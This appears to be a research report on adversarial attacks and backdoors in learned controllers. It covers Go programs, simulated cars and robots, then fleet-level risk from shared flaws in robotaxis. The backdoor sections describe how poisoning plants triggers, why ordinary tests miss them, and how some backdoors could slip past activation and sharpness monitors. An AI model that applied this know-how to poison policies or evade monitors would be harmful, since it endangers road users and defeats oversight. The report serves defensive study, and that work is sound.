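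People can exploit the weakness too. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other strong Go programs in the same way. The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People could apparently adapt the attack to a new program more easily than the trained adversary could.

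The Go results are strong evidence that superhuman average skill doesn't guarantee robustness. Skill may still help, since the attack on KataGo took far more computation than the attacks on the humanoids and worked less often when KataGo searched more.

### Three defences for KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

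In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence after more than a year of such training and added two of their own. The first ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If processing the board in patches caused the blindness to large rings, the new network should have been immune.

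| Defended program | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offers a "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
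| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended program lost to some new adversary, and all but one of these adversaries used a ring. People find the variations on the ring similar and about equally easy to defend against. The defended programs had evidently learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

The defences did make attacks harder. With 65,536 visits, the December 2023 version lost only 27% of games to the ring adversary, according to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary from outside the nine-round series needed less than 5% of the computing time its victim had used, but its win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Reporting only one of those two win rates would be very misleading.

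The main obstacle was finding new attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders against known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, if researchers can find attacks with less computation. Their experiments end in 2024 and don't cover later versions of KataGo.

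*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that looks for a policy's weaknesses using less compute because it doesn't train an opponent. It searches for varied starting situations that the policy handles badly. This variety could help because trained adversaries usually exploit only the first weakness that works.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice a policy that trains against itself encounters mainly the situations that its own style of play produces. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them. These groups also come in a huge number of variations, for example in the size of the ring and what lies inside it. Training an adversary turns up one or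 two of these variations, and nothing in the training rewards finding the rest.

The gift attack has a similar cause. Go has a rule against repeating earlier positions, but the rule almost never affects the best move. KataGo's network receives information about this rule, but in the positions the adversary sets up, the network's predictions stay the same when the rule changes. The developer's best guess is that the network learned to ignore the rule from many ordinary games where it didn't matter.

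Self-play also works best when skill is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. Beating the previous version then shows real progress. But the Go adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) compares the same pattern among the humanoids to rock-paper-scissors, and recommends training against a wider range of opponents and testing safety-critical policies by attacking them.

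This matters for driving policies that learn by self-play. GIGAFLOW's simulated drivers vary more in their behavior than KataGo's opponents did, because each has different reward weights, and this may close some of the gaps. Still, a low incident rate among copies of one policy is the same kind of evidence that made KataGo look safe.

### Cars trained to cause crashes

An adversary in traffic needs limits, because a car that may do anything can ram the victim from behind at high speed, and such a crash is weak evidence of how well the victim drives. Gleave and colleagues left driving out of their study because it is not a contest in which one side must lose, so a hostile driver might be able to harm even the best possible policy.

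Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, chose a task in which most collisions would be the victim's fault. Two simulated cars drive along a straight highway. The victim follows and tries to stay two seconds behind, while the adversary controls the speed of the car ahead. It can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, and its speed must stay within a set range. Its reward grows as the gap closes:

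reward = min(1 / time gap in seconds, 100)

If the adversary brakes hard, a car following two seconds behind at the same speed can avoid a crash by braking equally hard, provided it reacts within two seconds. To cause a crash, the adversary therefore has to find a mistake in the following car's behaviour.

The team tested one follower trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. The table shows the average number of collisions in 2,500 five-minute drives.

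| Speed range of the car ahead | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 m/s | 487 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 m/s | 315 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 30 m/s | 800 | 0 |
| 12 to 35 m/s | 644 | 2.0 |

Both followers had completed ten hours of conventional tests without a collision, and the imitation policy had looked like the safer of the two in those tests. By the rule of three, ten hours without a collision is compatible with a rate of about one collision every three hours, so the tests were weak evidence of safety even in ordinary driving.

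The adversary also exposed a specific flaw in the imitation policy. When the gap exceeded two seconds, the policy kept accelerating to close it, even if the car ahead was already slowing down. In one training run, the adversary repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was approaching fast, then braked as hard as it could. In another, it slowed both cars, waited until they had sped up again, and then braked. Developers can use a finding like this to fix the policy, but they couldn't tell what to fix from a collision count alone.

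Stronger adversaries might cause more collisions than these counts show. A perfect adversary would cause at least as many collisions with a wider speed range, because the wider range includes every speed in the narrower one. Yet raising the top speed from 30 to 35 metres per second lowered the number of collisions with the imitation policy, so the adversaries had missed some of the available attacks. Against the reinforcement learning policy, they found their few collisions late in training and might have found more with longer training. The study compared only one policy of each kind, and the two had different networks and inputs, so it does not show that reinforcement learning is generally safer than imitation.

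*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) offers another way to keep an adversary plausible, which is to require it to behave in a way that would make sense with some possible partner. The paper's tasks are cooperative, so an adversary without this requirement can bring the shared score to zero just by refusing to do its part. In a cooking game, an adversary trained with the requirement revealed that the victim relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen. The equivalent in traffic would be a driver whose habits are sensible but new to the victim, such as a visitor from a region with different customs at junctions.

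### Has anyone found a weakness in Ace?

Skilled athletes look for weaknesses in an opponent and exploit them, as a trained adversary does, so repeated matches against Ace, the table tennis robot, would be a natural test. Of the eight professionals in the 2026 matches, only Shiomi came back for a second session, and did worse than in the first. One returning player is too little evidence to show that Ace has no exploitable habits.

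Ace's habits are hard to read. Hirano told Sony AI that she could usually guess what a human opponent expected or felt, but had no idea what the robot was thinking. Ace also varies the direction and spin of its shots, partly to be less predictable. But Futurism's *Botty Supreme* quotes lead engineer Peter Dürr as saying that professionals are "very good at adapting to their opponent and finding weaknesses", and that the team is still working on this.

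Experience with Go suggests that training an opponent to beat a policy is a better test than waiting for rematches. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but according to Wang and colleagues, nobody was known to have exploited its weakness before they trained an adversary. Sony AI could train a simulated opponent against a frozen copy of Ace, then ask a professional to try that opponent's strategy.

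### Do the Go results apply to traffic?

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a small difference between two of them can decide a game. A policy that only has to keep its distance from one car faces far fewer kinds of situation, so it may be less vulnerable, and the low collision count of the reinforcement learning follower fits that explanation. Driving through a city is much more complex, though.

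Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to achieve robustness. Go programs play far better than people, an adversary can choose only among legal moves, and training already involves an opponent that is trying to win. Road vehicles have none of these advantages. Both arguments are reasonable, and a developer still has to measure how vulnerable a particular driving policy is.

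Most road users are not trying to cause a crash, and an adversary's win rate doesn't predict how often ordinary opponents will run into the weakness. KataGo was in public use for years before anyone exploited the ring, which suggests that such a weakness can stay almost harmless until someone looks for it. Once one person finds it, others can copy the method.

Some failures can happen without a hostile driver. The speeding up and slowing down that exposed the imitation policy's weakness resembles stop-and-go traffic. To find out which crashes ordinary traffic could cause, a tester can replay each one with small changes to the adversary's timing and speed. A crash that still happens when the car ahead brakes a second earlier or later will probably occur in ordinary traffic, while one that requires braking within a particular tenth of a second will rarely occur by chance.

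## Checking a policy for tampering during training

The attackers in the last two sections looked for weaknesses in a policy that its developers had trained honestly. An attacker who can interfere with the training, which researchers call *poisoning*, can plant a weakness instead. Attackers usually aim to create a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen *trigger* is present. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a physical object, an unusual arrangement of ordinary things or a sequence of movements by an opponent.

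### How a backdoor arises

A policy learns to take the actions that earn reward during training. In a poisoned training run, a small share of situations contain the trigger, and in those the attacker's chosen action appears to earn the most reward. The policy therefore learns to take that action whenever it observes the trigger. Rewards are normal in all other situations, so it also learns the normal task.

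Altered recordings can have the same effect on a policy that learns by imitation. The backdoor in *AttackVLA* (2025) makes a vision-language-action model carry out a long sequence of movements the attacker chose when it sees a certain object and its instruction contains a certain phrase.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two quantities:

attack success = average probability of the attacker's action when the trigger is present

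loss of ordinary performance = average of | V(s) for a clean policy − V(s) for the backdoored policy | without the trigger

The attacker wants the first to be close to 1 and the second close to 0. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes backdoors that force a single action from those that switch the whole policy. A single-action backdoor could make a car turn sharply at a critical moment, while a policy-switching one could send it to a hospital instead of a school, by whatever route the policy selects.

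### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the trigger for a driving policy is a combination of three things, such as a certain sticker on a stop sign, a white van beside it and a cyclist ahead. If each appears independently in one test drive out of 50, all three appear together in

(1/50)³ = 1 drive in 125,000.

A thousand random drives have a 0.8% chance of including the trigger. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 375,000 drives, which would take about three and a half years of continuous driving at five minutes per drive. The tester would then expect about three crashes, which could easily be mistaken for accidents. If the sticker is the attacker's own design, it will never appear in a random test.

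Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained a clean agent and a backdoored one to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. The backdoored agent walked into the lava when it saw the trigger, a cross formed by some of the lava squares. Over 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both agents succeeded about 95% of the time.

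### TrojDRL and the first backdoors on Atari

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed were the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents. They trained agents on six Atari games and used a small patch in the upper left corner of the screen as the trigger. To make an agent take one chosen action, they had to alter only 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. In Breakout, they counted how many states passed before the agent lost a life.

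| Breakout agent | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 613 | 723 |
| Backdoored by an attacker who could also change the agent's actions in training | 660 | 24 |
| Backdoored by an attacker who could change only observations and rewards | 621 | 26 |
| Backdoored to act at random | 741 | 20 |

Without the trigger, the backdoored agents lasted at least as long as the clean one. The differences between them are probably due to chance, because individual results varied by several hundred states.

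*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later compared game scores for the same method with 0.3% of the training states altered. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents averaged 495 points in Breakout and 17,113 in Q\*bert, compared with 477 and 17,322 for clean agents. With the trigger, the backdoored agents took the attacker's action 98.5% of the time in Breakout and 88.2% in Q\*bert.

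Atari turned out to be an easy target. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, comparing its own attack with a version of TrojDRL that doesn't change the agent's actions. "Performance kept" is the attacked agent's return without the trigger, as a share of a clean agent's return.

| Task | TrojDRL: attack success | TrojDRL: performance kept | SleeperNets: attack success | SleeperNets: performance kept |
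|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.8% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging onto a simulated highway | 57.2% | 91.4% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Steering a simulated robot car | 86.7% | 81.3% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Simulated car racing | 73.0% | 26.6% | 100% | 97.0% |

TrojDRL uses the same altered reward in every situation. In some situations, that reward is too small to outweigh what the agent loses later by taking the attacker's action. In others, it is large enough to distort the agent's ordinary behaviour, and testers would notice a racing policy that kept only a quarter of its performance. SleeperNets avoids both problems by adapting the altered rewards to the situation, so good performance on the normal task is no evidence that a policy is clean.

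### What access the attacker needs

The SleeperNets attack assumes that someone has broken into the computer that runs the training. It can also require very large changes to the rewards, which a developer might notice. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) found in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that earlier attacks fail once the developer keeps rewards within their natural range. Their own attack stayed within that range and still reached 100% success in several environments.

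Daze, a 2026 attack by Rathbun and colleagues, needs no access to rewards. Many robot simulators output only the next state, and the developer's own code calculates the reward. A tampered simulator can produce bad outcomes whenever the agent ignores the trigger, so the developer's reward penalises the agent. In five simulated robot tasks, the backdoor worked 92% to 99% of the time. Ordinary performance ranged from slightly above that of clean agents to 11% below it.

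The team then moved two of the policies to real robots. With the trigger present, a wheeled robot accelerated into an intersection and crashed, and a robot carrying a ball turned sharply and dropped it. These robot tests were demonstrations, and the success rates come from simulation. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also reports backdoors on a real wheeled robot, and notes that most earlier experiments used Atari-style games or simplified tasks in which the attacker fully controls what the agent observes. On a real robot, the trigger has to work through the robot's sensors.

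Other attacks need no control of the training run. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) describes three. The first corrupts a single software component, the buffer that stores the agent's recent experience. The second edits the weights, the numbers that define the trained network, after training. The third causes memory faults that change the weights while the policy is running. Vyas tested these attacks only on grid worlds and Atari. An attacker can also download a published policy, train a backdoor into it and republish it.

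How realistic each of these is depends on who builds the controller. The table gives a judgement, not a measurement.

| Way in | Games laboratory | Robot maker | Vehicle fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the whole training run | Only if it outsources training | Realistic if a contractor or cloud provider trains the policy | Mainly an insider |
| Tampered simulator | Possible with an unofficial copy of an emulator | Realistic, since many developers use other people's simulators | Less likely if the company wrote its own |
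| Tampered software component | Realistic | Realistic | Realistic, but harder if the company reviews outside code |
| Altered weights from a public source | Realistic if it builds on published agents | Realistic, since many robots may share a base model | Unlikely for a whole driving policy, possible for a part of it |
| Memory faults during use | Little reason to try | Requires access to the robot's computer | Requires access to the car's computer |

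The attacker also has to present the trigger. In a video game, this usually requires changing the screen image inside the software, but a robot or a car may respond to an object that anyone can put in front of it. Backdoors therefore matter more for robot makers and vehicle fleets than for labs that work on games, even though most of the experiments use games.

### Checking where data, code and weights came from

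When training ends, a developer can compute a *cryptographic hash* of the policy file, a short string derived from the file's contents, and later compare it with the hash of the file on the finished robot. Any edit to the weights in between changes the hash. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already there when training ended, or a memory fault that occurs after the file has loaded. For a downloaded policy, a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released.

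Inspecting the training data is harder because an attacker may alter very little of it. If 0.025% of the states have been changed, as in TrojDRL, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of including at least one changed state. For a 95% chance, the inspector needs a sample of about 12,000, and must then recognise the trigger. SleeperNets needed to alter only about 0.001% of the states in Breakout, so the same 95% chance would require a sample of about 300,000.

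Rathbun and colleagues recommend training on isolated systems and suggest looking for outliers in the rewards. This could expose the SleeperNets attack when it changes rewards by large amounts, but a simple range check would miss the later attack that keeps rewards within normal limits. They also advise using open-source or in-house simulators and examining the code for tampering. They warn that this inspection can miss tampering that looks like domain randomisation, which also deliberately disturbs the agent's observations and actions.

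### Searching for the trigger

A tester can also try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished policy. Kiourti and colleagues tried this on their Breakout agents with Neural Cleanse, a method developed for image classifiers. It exposed the trigger that forced one action but not the one that caused random actions, because the method relies on a trigger always leading to the same output.

When an opponent's behaviour triggers the backdoor, the tester can train another opponent to find that behaviour. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for simulated robots in two-player games. The trained opponent acts for 10 to 40 steps, then stands still for about 50 while the program records the tested policy's performance. A clean policy should do well against a motionless opponent, so a collapse in performance suggests a backdoor. The pause is the main difference from the adversarial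 policies in the previous section, which keep interfering until the game ends.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each setting. With several searches from different random starting points, the method classified every agent correctly. A single search found about 80% of the backdoors in three of the games, but for some kinds of backdoor the success rate was as low as 11.6%. At that rate, if searches succeed independently, a tester would need 25 of them for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. One full search took about six hours on a single graphics processor.

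Fifty correct results out of 50 are still compatible with a miss rate of about 6%, by the rule of three, and the same applies to false alarms. The method may also work less well against attackers who know about it and adapt, although Guo and colleagues argue that adapting makes the backdoor weaker and easier to notice. They tested it only in simulated contests, where the natural place to look for a trigger is the opponent's movements. In a camera image, a trigger could be any object, colour or arrangement, and the tester has to decide which of these to search for.

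### Inspecting activations and behaviour

A trigger that looks harmless on the screen may still produce unusual *activations*, the signals inside the network. Vyas and colleagues recorded 64 activations in the grid world over 10,000 episodes without a trigger and trained simple classifiers to recognise anything abnormal. The classifiers detected up to 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of the clean ones.

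That false-alarm rate would be a nuisance. A robot that completes 480 cycles in a shift would cause about 14 false alarms if each cycle counts as an episode. The result also comes from one backdoor in one simple environment. A related method, which sorts activations into clusters, failed in an earlier test by Kiourti and colleagues. Samples containing the trigger fell into the same cluster as clean samples, even when they made up 10% of the training samples.

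Another option is to filter the observations before they reach the policy. Vyas and colleagues tested a published filter in Breakout, and it removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen. It failed when the trigger was a missing brick, which looks normal but can't occur in that position in ordinary play. The filter also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

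These methods need clean examples for comparison, and a developer whose simulator has been tampered with may have none. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) is designed for someone who can only download the finished policy. It looks for shifts in how often the policy chooses each action, since several known backdoors change these frequencies. A backdoor that acts only once, at a critical moment, would probably change them much less.

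### Repairing the policy

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor only if the new data, simulator and software are clean. Fine-tuning, which continues training the existing policy, takes less computation but is less reliable. BackdooRL, a 2021 paper on an attack in two-player games, found that fine-tuning did not remove all of the backdoor behaviour.

Guo and colleagues first find a trigger, then look for good actions to replace the bad ones that followed it, and retrain the policy on a mixture of corrected and ordinary games. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often than agents repaired by fine-tuning alone. For four-legged robots, the results got worse with more than 1,000 examples of the trigger. The repair can't target a trigger that nobody has found. It also produces a new policy, so the developer has to repeat the performance and safety tests.

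### Methods that keep a network able to learn

Neural networks that train for a long time can lose their ability to learn, a problem called *plasticity loss*. Developers counter it with methods such as limiting the size of the weights or resetting inactive parts of the network. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how seven such methods affect backdoors. They ran 14,664 cases on simulated control tasks, including some that combined methods.

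Only one of the seven, *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), made backdoors stronger. SAM steers training towards weights that can change slightly without much loss of performance. This seems to protect the backdoor too, because later updates are less likely to destroy it. The effect was largest when the attacker added the backdoor to a policy that had already finished training. In that case, SAM raised average attack success on robot tasks from 17.8% to 32.6%, and one combination of SAM with other methods raised it to 41.8%. Performance on the normal task also improved, from 0.745 to 0.814 with SAM alone and to 0.915 with that combination, so the more dangerous policy would look better in an ordinary test.

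The other methods weakened backdoors to varying degrees, again mostly in policies that had finished training. Limiting the size of the weights is a poor defence because it cut attack success by an average of 17% but also cut normal performance by 20%. Avoiding SAM isn't a complete defence either, because an attacker who retrains a downloaded policy can choose the training method.

Ma and colleagues also suggest watching the *sharpness* of training, or how steeply the training error rises when the weights change slightly. Backdoors made sharpness fluctuate far more than usual. However, normal values differ widely between tasks. SAM also removed about 98% of the sharpness that backdoors caused, so a monitor based on sharpness could miss the backdoors that SAM had strengthened.

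### Has anyone found a backdoor in a deployed controller?

Researchers planted all the backdoors described here in their own agents, none of which was in commercial or public use, and the attacks on physical robots were laboratory demonstrations. A deployed controller could still have an undetected backdoor, because a successful one leaves ordinary performance intact and investigators could mistake a crash it causes for a perception error.

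There are no known cases from which a developer could estimate how likely a backdoor is, so the choice of checks has to depend on who had access to the policy. If the policy was trained on isolated machines with reviewed code, recording and comparing hashes covers much of the remaining risk, but not the risk of a malicious insider. A policy built on downloaded weights also needs to be searched for triggers and monitored in use, because the developer can't inspect the training that produced those weights.

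## Estimating what a vulnerability would cost

A weakness in a controller can become more dangerous as the controller improves. A controller too poor to use outside the laboratory can do little damage, even if it has many weaknesses. When a controller performs almost as well as a person, people give it more work and supervise it less closely or not at all. Its copies share the same flaws, so one flaw can cause many failures, and wide use also makes the system a more rewarding target for attackers.

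This argument requires only that some weaknesses remain as controllers improve, as they did in the superhuman Go programs, not that better controllers have more weaknesses.

### Does better performance bring wider use?

Waymo's cars had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver by October 2023, according to Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million, 38 times as many. The French technology site Clubic reports that Waymo added 50 million of those miles in one quarter, about 550,000 a day, and has more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

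Most of the crashes that came with this growth were minor. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. Of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, more than 80% caused no apparent injury, and the Waymo car was stationary in 82.

Growth also depends on money and demand, so fleet size doesn't measure skill, but poor performance does limit growth. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after the construction-zone incidents. In October 2026 Tesla moved the end of its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. Elon Musk said the service stopped then because the company was still working on how to avoid hitting pets that are hard to see at night.

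### What happens to human supervision

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it. It discusses industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic system and take over if something goes wrong. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

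Taking over is also hard because operators lose manual skills they don't use, yet have to step in when the process is behaving abnormally and demands more skill than usual. They also need to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who suddenly has to take the wheel may have only seconds to understand the situation.

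A person also cannot check each decision a fast controller makes. Ace, the table tennis robot, makes a new decision every 32 milliseconds. At best, a supervisor can judge whether the resulting behaviour looks acceptable, and by then it may be too late to intervene.

When a policy improves, its supervisor may pay less attention, which can cancel much of the safety gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driving policy makes one dangerous mistake every 100 hours and an alert supervisor catches 90% of them. One mistake then gets through every 1,000 hours. The developer improves the policy so that it makes one mistake every 1,000 hours, but the supervisor, who now has almost nothing to do, catches only half. One mistake now gets through every 2,000 hours, so the tenfold improvement in the policy has made the system only twice as safe. If the developer removes the supervisor, one mistake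 gets through every 1,000 hours, the same rate as before the improvement.

Bainbridge's evidence comes from plants, flight decks and laboratories, so it doesn't show how quickly a driver's attention fades in a partly automated car. A driver on a busy street has more to look at than an operator watching a steady dial. Her remedies include regular practice, good alarms and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a growing problem. She also concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

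Driverless taxis have no driver who could become inattentive, but they still rely on remote staff and rescue crews. A company normally employs enough of these workers for an ordinary day.

### One flaw in many copies

A *common-mode failure* occurs when one flaw makes many copies of a system fail in the same way. It can leave the average failure rate unchanged. Suppose each of 4,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about four cars stop each day, and the number practically never reaches 20. If a shared fault causes them, all 4,000 cars stop on one day in 1,000, on average, and none stop on the other days. The average is four a day in both cases. With the shared fault, however, the fleet has an almost even chance of a perfect record over two years.

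Many cars in a fleet can share a flaw. When Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might drive into floodwater, the official estimate was that 100% of them had the defect, according to Fox Business. Cars with the same flaw can still fail at different times. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports at least 13 incidents for the 3,871 cars in the construction-zone recall, or about one for every 300 cars. Most of the others had presumably not encountered a closure they would have mishandled.

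A fault that reaches many cars at once is more serious. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some people were trapped for nearly two hours. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000, so 100 cars would be at most about a tenth of it. The Los Angeles Times reports hundreds of cars, which would make the share larger.

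Police reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that several vehicles ran into the back of stopped robotaxis. It also says the robotaxis stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers. Baidu had still not published a cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the commentary is right, the fault lay in the connection and the cars' emergency response, not in their driving policy. The Wuhan stoppage is therefore strong evidence that a fleet can fail together, but weak evidence about learned policies. The seven Waymo cars that drove into a closed lane on one day are a closer example of a driving policy failing in several cars at once, though on a much smaller scale.

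The delays in Wuhan also show how a common-mode failure can overwhelm support staff. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs ten minutes of assistance once a day. On average, seven cars need help at any moment, so 15 staff would usually be enough. But if 100 cars stop together, the last ones wait an hour before anyone starts helping them. The same number of failures can therefore do more harm when they happen at once.

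Copying also lets a correction spread as fast as a flaw. Waymo's first update to keep cars off flooded roads reached every affected car on the day of the incident, whereas nobody could retrain 4,000 human drivers in a day. But a quick update may not fix the problem. Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets afterwards, and CBS News reports that the freeway incidents of November 2026 came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

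### Is a widely used controller worth attacking?

Most of the cost of an attack is the one-time cost of finding it. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and brings in $20 for each car affected, perhaps through extortion. The attacker would lose money on a fleet of 400 cars, which would bring in $8,000, but make a profit on a fleet of 4,000, which would bring in $80,000. An attacker who wants disruption rather than money can also cause more of it by attacking a larger fleet.

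This is the least well-supported part of the argument, since the driving attacks that Demontis and colleagues surveyed were all research experiments done without real vehicles. A larger fleet also gives its owner more money and more reason to pay for security. The net effect of fleet size depends partly on whether the attacker must reach each car separately. A printed pattern affects only the cars that pass it, while a tampered software update could reach the whole fleet.

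### The cost of waiting

A controller that prevents many crashes can save lives overall even if it has some rare, serious failures. Keeping it off the road until those failures are fixed would allow deaths it could have prevented, but those deaths are harder to see. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a parked SUV. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to less than 6 miles per hour, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. The collision was widely reported, but crashes that are prevented don't make the news.

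Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND tried to count the lives that waiting would cost in *The Enemy of Good*, a report summarised in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). They modelled road deaths in the United States under 500 sets of assumptions. The summary compares two policies:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
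| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than an average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Share of miles reaches 80% | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, even though the late cars are excellent from the start and people adopt them faster. Introducing the cars early saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them. This is partly because cars in the model improve faster when they drive more.

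These results are for assumed futures, and the early one has not happened, since nobody could buy such a car in 2020. Waiting would also do less harm if developers could make most of the improvements in simulation instead of on public roads. Both scenarios treat safety as an average, so they would not account for the particular damage caused by a hundred failures at once. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles and says that he and his employers had no influence on the work.

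Kalra herself doesn't recommend releasing cars as soon as they are slightly better than average. She warns that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thinks the right moment is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Events in Wuhan support her concern about shutdowns. After a failure in which police reported no injuries, the service stopped for about four months, and in August it returned only to some outer districts.

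### A break-even calculation

Both sides of this argument fit into one formula:

expected harm per day = miles per day × ordinary failure rate + daily probability of a common-mode event × size of the event

The first part can be filled in with the figures from Waymo, which are the company's own, cover city streets and describe the whole vehicle rather than any one training method. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than the human benchmark predicts. At 550,000 miles a day, that is

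841 / 271.3 × 0.55 ≈ 1.7 injury crashes avoided per day.

Now suppose a shared flaw causes an injury crash in 5% of 4,000 cars. That makes 200 crashes, and

200 / 1.7 ≈ 117 days.

One such event would cancel almost four months of benefit. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because no robotaxi fleet is known to have had such an event and the 5% is an assumption. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

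| Assumption changed | Crashes caused | Crashes avoided per day | Time to cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1.7 | 117 days |
| 1% of cars crash | 40 | 1.7 | 23 days |
| 10% of cars crash | 400 | 1.7 | 235 days |
| Every car crashes | 4,000 | 1.7 | 6.4 years |
| Fleet of 20,000, same miles per car | 1,000 | 8.5 | 117 days |
| Lower human crash rate for San Francisco, from the IIHS study | 200 | 0.9 | 223 days |
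| Half the miles are empty and people would not drive them | 200 | 0.67 | 299 days |
| Lower San Francisco rate and empty miles together | 200 | 0.26 | 2.1 years |

The basic calculation includes the human crashes expected on miles Waymo drives empty, and the row for empty miles adjusts for this. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If the same passengers drove themselves, many of those miles would disappear, along with the crashes expected on them. The adjustment is probably too large, since human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares.

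The time a fleet needs to prevent as many crashes as a failure causes doesn't depend on its size, because a fleet five times as large prevents five times as many crashes and has five times as many cars that can fail. Growth alone therefore doesn't make a worthwhile system harmful. But a larger fleet can have more crashes at once, and 1,000 simultaneous injury crashes could overwhelm a city's hospitals when 200 might not.

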